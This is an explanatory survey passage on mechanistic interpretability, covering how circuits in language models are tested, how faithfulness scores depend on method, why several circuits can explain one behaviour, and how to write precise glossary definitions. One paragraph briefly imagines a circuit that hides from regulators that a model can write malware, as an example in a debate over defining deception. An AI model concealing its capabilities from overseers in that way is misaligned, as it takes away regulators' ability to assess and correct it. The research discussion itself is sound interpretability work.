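Authors also differ on whether a circuit has to come with an explanation. Nanda requires the computation to be understandable. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats finding the subgraph and explaining its parts as separate steps, so in that paper an unexplained list of edges can be a circuit.

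### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues score a circuit by how strongly it prefers the right name. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and they subtract the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. For the full model $M$, the average difference is 3.56. To score a circuit $C$, they replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average score in this condition is $F(C)$. They then apply three tests:

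- A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, meaning that it does the task about as well as the full model.
- It is complete if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit. The circuit and the model must still match after researchers remove the same nodes from both.
- It is minimal if, for every node $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Each node must matter at least when certain others are missing.

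A hypothetical model with two heads shows why all three are necessary. Head A adds 2.0 to the score. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 1.8 if someone removes A.

| Heads left working | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A | 2.0 |
| B | 1.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

A circuit containing only head A is faithful, because it scores 2.0, the same as the full model. But it isn't complete, because its score falls to 0 without A, while the full model still has B and scores 1.8. A researcher who knew only this circuit would wrongly expect removing A to eliminate the behaviour.

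A and B together are faithful and complete, since they are the whole model. They are also minimal. Removing B makes no difference while A is present, but if A is already missing, removing B lowers the score from 1.8 to 0. If B is already missing, removing A lowers the score from 2.0 to 0. Adding a third head that never did anything would leave the circuit faithful and complete, but not minimal.

Head B alone scores 1.8 out of 2.0, so it is 90% faithful, although it does nothing when the model runs normally. Testing B alone means removing A, which makes B start working. The completeness test detects this because removing B drops the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 2.0.

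When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They guess that the backups result from dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing parts.

The finished circuit's score was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it was 87% faithful. Completeness was harder to test because there are about 67 million sets of nodes to remove, even if each of the 26 heads counts as a single node. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, but they then searched for sets that would make it fail and found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. For minimality, they found a suitable set for every node, but the least important nodes changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's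 score.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It was about as faithful as the full one, but they found it was incomplete when they removed whole groups of heads. If a paper reports only faithfulness, readers can't tell whether its circuit is missing components like these.

"Completeness" means different things in different papers. Ameisen and colleagues' "completeness score" measures how much of the influence in an attribution graph comes from features rather than errors. A graph with a high score wouldn't necessarily pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which involves removing nodes from the real model.

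### How the test changes the score

Before calculating faithfulness, researchers have to decide how to remove the parts of the model outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to remove whole nodes or single edges, what to replace them with, and which positions in the text to do this at. They compared seven earlier works, and no two had made the same choices.

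They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. Depending on the method, the 87% score rose above 100% or fell below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it favors the wrong one. Scores were much higher when they removed single edges than when they removed nodes, and lower when they removed heads at every position instead of keeping them at the positions where the circuit uses them. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

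The result even depended on whether the scores were averaged before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average score. But it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores first, while Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got much higher figures.

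An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found recoveries of tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. This can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. However, recoveries also varied widely within the middle half of the prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

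Which connections belong to a circuit can depend on which of these methods is used, even when the model's program is known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that were compiled from known programs instead of trained. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". The connection from the input to its attention head carries only the characters' positions, which the program needs but which are the same for any text. Replacing the connection's value with one from another text therefore changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit. It is included if the value is set to zero instead, because that destroys the position information. Three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly, but only after Miller and colleagues defined the correct answer by the same kind of replacement that the searches used.

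The replacement therefore helps define the task. Wang and colleagues' averages come from sentences that also call for a name, so they preserve the information that a name comes next. Their circuit explains how GPT-2 Small predicts one of two names over the other, but not how it predicts that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues suggest setting activations to zero to include that as well. Wang and colleagues had found that zeros gave noisy results, so the broader question may be harder to answer cleanly.

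### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed, more than one circuit can pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

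They then tried to explain what each neuron does as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. A network can compute XOR from these in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it can check separately for each input being 1 alone. On average, 535.8 explanations fitted the neurons' activations in each of the 85 circuits, for a total of about 45,500.

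When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

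These networks are far simpler than language models. The test was also easier than Wang and colleagues', because a circuit only had to give the right answers. In the two-head example, A alone, B alone and the pair would all pass. Testing for completeness and minimality might therefore rule out many of the 85 circuits. But most of the 45,500 explanations are different interpretations of what the neurons in the same circuit are doing, and these tests wouldn't settle which interpretation is right.

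Language models have too many possible circuits to check each one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, and a circuit can include or omit each edge. Researchers therefore use fast methods to estimate each edge's importance and keep the edges that score above a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studied one family of these methods, based on edge attribution patching. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), that study found that merely paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly. Variation also appeared in exact calculations on GPT-2 Small for two tasks, so the fast estimates aren't its only cause.

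Sentence structure also affects which circuit is found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research in which different templates for the task with John and Mary led to different circuits, which fell into families. The same review also cites a more stable circuit, used for matching verbs to their subjects in Gemma 2B, that was highly consistent between English and Spanish.

A circuit that fails on new prompts may simply be a poor circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes tests of circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found on sentences with the names in one order and scored on sentences with the other. The circuit found on sentences with the right name first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the other order. The circuit found on sentences with that other order scored only 0.12 on them. Neither circuit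 worked well even on the sentences it was found on, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the model uses different circuits for the two orders.

The circuits may differ only in unimportant edges and share a stable core. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* allows for this, because its measures count every edge equally, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) provides evidence against it. The paper compares circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices. These circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.2746 against 0.4230. But when the paper compared what the circuits do, agreement was almost exactly at chance level (Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 1 is perfect agreement), so at least in that experiment they weren't minor variants of the same mechanism.

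Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if each explanation lets people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The evidence on control is discouraging so far. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. Circuits of whole components were consistent, but those for different tasks overlapped so much that removing one impaired performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Removing a circuit of neurons mostly impaired its own task, but few neurons recurred across circuits for the same task. Both kinds of circuit had passed tests of whether the model needs them.

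One response is to stop defining a circuit as a fixed list of parts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* gives every edge an importance score instead of marking it as in or out of the circuit. This removes the arbitrary threshold, though the scores still depend on how researchers measure performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility of a circuit that varies with the input, which would make capability circuits more like query-level ones.

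### Questions for a paper that reports a circuit

1. What are the nodes and edges, and which parts of the model did the authors leave running without counting them? In Wang and colleagues' circuit, these include every MLP layer.
2. Does the circuit explain one prompt or a dataset? If it is a dataset, how varied are the sentences?
3. What did the authors put in place of the parts they removed, and what information did the replacement preserve? Whatever it preserved is outside the explanation.
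4. How faithful is the circuit on individual prompts, as well as on average? A score above 100% is as much a mismatch as one below.
5. Did the authors remove parts of the circuit from the full model too? Without this check, they may have missed a backup or mistaken one for the main component.
6. Does the circuit do better than a random one of the same size?
7. Do paraphrased prompts or another search method lead to the same circuit? If not, do the different versions at least do the same thing?
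8. What happens to other tasks when someone removes the circuit? This matters most if the authors want to use it to control the model.
9. If the circuit comes from a substitute model, which of its steps did the authors test in the original?
10. Did the authors try to fit a second explanation to the same parts? If they tested only one, its success doesn't rule out the others.

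## Writing a definition that others can apply

Researchers disagree about what "feature" and "circuit" mean, and anyone who writes a glossary entry or survey section on either term has to deal with that disagreement. The writer can define the term loosely and give examples, or define it strictly enough that two readers would classify the same cases the same way. Researchers have argued for both approaches, and a good entry can use elements of each.

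### The case for loose terms

Nanda's glossary calls a feature a "fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and explains it with nine examples. They range from a single token, such as the last one in "Eiffel Tower", to a whole text, such as a Bible verse. After reading them, a newcomer who knows no linear algebra could probably recognise a tenth, and would rarely learn to do so as quickly from a formula.

Examples can also give readers an idea the author didn't intend. All nine of Nanda's examples are properties that people already have words for, so a reader might conclude that every feature has a human name. Nanda considers that an open question but discusses it only in the notes below the list. An entry that relies on examples needs at least one that doesn't fit the pattern the others share.

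Survey authors have another reason to keep their definitions loose, because they have to describe hypotheses without assuming them. Barez and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about the mathematical form of features, and their definition mentions only a geometric structure. If the definition required features to be directions, the hypothesis that features are directions would be true by definition. The circle in which some models arrange the days of the week would then not count as a feature, when it should count as evidence against the hypothesis.

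A young field may also settle on the wrong concept. Someone who defined a feature in 2023 as an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would have had to rewrite the definition by 2026, when researchers returned to neurons. The definition by Barez and colleagues covers both dictionary entries and neurons because it leaves open what a feature looks like. It still requires evidence that the feature predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it.

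### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues argue for precision because one word can stand for different measurable quantities, which makes results hard to compare. Suppose one paper reports that a layer "encodes" refusal because a probe predicts refusals from it with 90% accuracy. Another reports the same because changing the layer raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. Neither result confirms or contradicts the other, since one measures how well the layer predicts refusals and the other measures how much changing it affects them.

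To separate such claims, they use three levels defined by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation: association, intervention and counterfactual. They apply these levels to the earlier example of a chat model that refuses some requests. Let $h$ be an activation and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The numbers below are invented.

At the level of association, researchers only observe the model and ask whether the activation predicts refusal:

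$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

Suppose we give a model 100 prompts. An activation in one layer is high on 50 of them, and the model refuses 45 of those. The activation is low on the other 50, and the model refuses 5 of those. We can therefore usually predict refusal from the activation, but this layer may not compute whether to refuse. An earlier layer might detect harmful requests and separately cause both the high activation and the refusal.

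At the level of intervention, researchers set the activation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, which Pearl's notation marks with "do":

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

Suppose refusals rise from 50 to 80 when researchers set the activation high on every prompt. They can now say that raising the activation increases refusals on prompts like these, but not that it would work against new kinds of jailbreak.

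A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, such as whether the model would have refused a jailbreak prompt it answered if the activation had been high. The rise from 50 to 80 refusals doesn't settle this, because 30 prompts may have switched from compliance to refusal, or 40 may have done so while 10 switched the other way. Even a correct answer for this prompt would not apply to others without a further model of how the variables affect each other.

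A doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. The rerun shows what the model would have done under that exact edit. It doesn't settle questions about a concept, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, because many different edits could count as that change. An edit can also affect how later layers process everything else. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer, so an entry that makes claims about single prompts should name the edit.

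They also ran a pilot study of how often a paper's wording goes beyond its evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated 186 claims from 50 papers under human oversight, assigning one level to each claim's method and another to its wording. The wording was at a higher level in 53.5% of the claims it could score, or 47% after excluding claims that went too far only through conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The study treated "may encode" like "encodes", so it measures how a hasty reader could misunderstand a paper, not whether the findings are wrong.

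The paper's own inconsistent use of "encodes" shows how hard it is to be precise. In the rating instructions, the word makes a counterfactual claim, but in the checklist for authors it means only an association. Elsewhere, the paper says that a model encodes a concept only if it uses it, which would be tested by intervention. Someone who trains a probe and writes "encodes" has overclaimed by two levels, by one, or not at all, depending on which passage is applied. A glossary entry can prevent this confusion by stating the level of evidence each common verb requires.

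### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, which defines exactly what it means for a simple description to be true of a complicated network. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it as the idea that a coarse causal model can faithfully simplify a detailed one. The main test is the interchange intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a researcher proposes that it adds $x$ and $y$ first, then $z$. A simple model of this proposal has one intermediate variable, $S = x + y$, and outputs $S + z$. The researcher picks out the neurons that supposedly hold $S$ and runs the network on two inputs. For (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9.

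The researcher then makes the same swap in both models. In the simple model, replacing 3 with 9 in the first run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies the chosen neurons' activations from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 12, the two models agree on this pair. If the neurons hold only $x$, the network outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and the proposal fails on this pair. The final score is the share of pairs on which the two models agree.

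A wrong proposal can pass this test if the inputs are poorly chosen. If the second input is (4, 2, 6), $S$ is 6 and the simple model predicts 6 + 3 = 9. Neurons that hold only $x$ also lead to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. A definition that uses this test should require inputs on which rival explanations predict different outputs. A high score also doesn't show that the description is the only one that fits, and the method needs a proposed description to test.

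### What strict definitions exclude

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the philosophy of science to set four conditions for an explanation in this field:

- It explains the network itself, not a larger product that combines the network with tools and prompts.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient abstractions.
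- It follows causes step by step from beginning to end, without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The conditions exclude a lot of work. Reading a model's written reasoning fails the first condition because it explains the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that research by Varma and colleagues fails the second because it relies on a hypothetical measure of how efficient a circuit is. The third resembles the end-to-end definition that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, rules out most early work in the field, including induction heads. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same four conditions, but it is a companion paper, so it isn't evidence that other researchers can apply them.

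Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that excluded work can still be useful. This is true, but people use labels to choose what to read, and a newcomer may never see a paper that a survey excludes. The conditions do less harm when a writer applies them to claims instead of whole papers. A reader learns more from "this account doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern" than from "this isn't mechanistic".

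A strict definition can also rely on another word that is just as vague. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, and another withholds public figures' home addresses. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. If "deceptive" means concealing what the model knows, all three are deceptive. The standard definition in philosophy is narrower, requiring an intention to cause a false belief. But researchers who adopt it have to establish that a model has intentions, which is at least as controversial as whether it is deceptive.

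Research on introspection offers better evidence that a precise definition can lead to better experiments. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies measured only how accurately a model reported on itself. But a model that predicts, say, 80% of its own answers correctly may not be introspecting, because another model might do just as well after studying those answers. Philosophers pointed out the difference between direct access to one's own states and inference from outside. This led researchers to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs.

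### Where the two sides differ

The two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set strict conditions for explanations, but like Barez and colleagues they don't commit to any particular form for features. The two sides still disagree about whether to use a name before the evidence supports it. Nanda's approach lets people talk about a feature while they are still looking for it, but readers may mistake a guess for a finding. A writer can avoid most of this risk by writing "candidate feature" until someone has tested it.

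Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a network has a single correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, although they accept that the detail a person needs depends on their purpose. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and think the best way to divide it may depend on whether the goal is to control its outputs or to detect deception. If they are right, an entry should state what its definition is for, and doing so is good practice even if they are wrong.

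It is easier to test whether precise definitions help readers agree. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models rate the same 186 claims using the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and set a minimum of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for ratings of the method's level, but only 0.56 for ratings of the wording's level. All seven models gave the wording the same level for 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims rated too strong ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the models.

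So even detailed instructions with worked examples left a lot of disagreement about ordinary verbs. The study can't show whether looser instructions would have done worse, because every model received the same instructions. Some of the agreement between models may also come from their training on similar text.

To compare Nanda's definition of "feature" directly with the one by Barez and colleagues, a researcher could give each definition to a different group of readers and ask both groups to label the same cases. If the groups differ consistently, the definitions cover different cases. If readers within one group disagree, their definition is hard to apply.

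The analysis has to correct for chance, because readers can agree often simply because a very strict definition excludes nearly everything. If two readers each say "yes" to a random 10% of cases, they agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 88% would be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

### The parts of an entry

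A usable entry starts with the kind of object the term refers to. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle, which is what carries information inside the network, and its content, which is what that information is about. These terms name the two senses of "feature" described earlier. "The French feature" could mean either, while "the French direction" can only mean the vehicle.

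A definition should separate the criterion, which describes what must be true, from the test, which describes how to find out. Defining features as whatever a sparse autoencoder finds merges the two, so the autoencoder can never be wrong about what counts as a feature. The entry should also list synonyms, words that are easily mistaken for synonyms, and the term's first known source. A borderline case shows readers where the definition stops being clear, and a revision date lets them judge how much later work the entry could have missed.

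The entry below defines "representation". Its criterion comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose three conditions Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Representation of a property, as in "layer 12 represents that the text is French" |
| Kind of object | A pattern of activations in a named part of the network. The pattern is the vehicle and the property is the content. |
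| Criterion | The pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and changing the pattern can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. |
| Test | (1) A probe predicts the property on new texts much better than a probe trained on random labels does. (2) Removing the information makes the model worse at continuing French texts, but not English ones. (3) Copying the pattern from a French text into a run on an English text makes a French continuation more likely. (4) Copying the layer's whole activation does so too. Choose the thresholds before the experiment. |
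| What to write | After test 1 alone, "French is readable from layer 12". After all four, "layer 12 represents French on the texts tested". Neither result shows that French is represented only there. |
| Synonyms | Authors often use "encodes" for this, but some use it for test 1 alone. "Decodable" is not a synonym, because it requires only test 1. |
| Sources | Harding (2023) for the criterion, as paraphrased by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The word is older, and Geoffrey Hinton was writing about distributed representations by 1986. |
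| Borderline case | Two layers hold the same information, so removing it from one changes nothing. Write "use not established", then remove it from both. |
| Revised | December 2026 |

The fourth test is an addition to Harding's conditions, and the earlier example of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth shows why it is necessary. Jordan's activation was (0, 1) and Ruth's was (0, −1), and the model used only the first coordinate, which was always 0. If positive values favour "basketball", the unused direction (1, 1) still passes the first three tests:

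1. The sum of the coordinates is 1 for Jordan and −1 for Ruth, so a probe along this direction predicts the sport.
2. Removing the direction turns Jordan's activation into (−0.5, 0.5) and Ruth's into (0.5, −0.5), which pushes both answers the wrong way.
3. Copying Jordan's part along the direction into Ruth's activation gives (1, 0), which favours "basketball".

Copying Jordan's whole activation into Ruth's run exposes the problem, because the first coordinate stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. A true claim can fail the fourth test if the activation carries two things whose effects cancel out, so a failure only means that the claim is unproven. Reviewers of a draft entry can look for cases like this one, which meet every written condition but still seem wrong.

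### Whether entries help newcomers

Readers can agree on how to apply a definition without having learned much from it. Olah and Carter didn't measure how much time good explanations save, and citations show that people use a document but not how well it teaches them.

Anecdotes are hard to interpret too. Chan still met people who confused superposition with polysemanticity after Nanda's glossary had explained the difference. The explanation may not have worked, or those people may never have read it.

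A trial with learners could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would assign newcomers at random to an old or a new entry, then ask them to judge claims from papers they hadn't seen. Some cases should come from small networks built from known programs, so that there is a right answer. If 60% of readers of the old entry and 75% of readers of the new one judged a case correctly, the trial would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

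Most glossary writers can't recruit 300 newcomers, but they can give a draft definition to three people along with five cases, two of them borderline, and have each person label the cases alone. Where the labels differ, the writer can ask each person which words they relied on and rewrite those words first.
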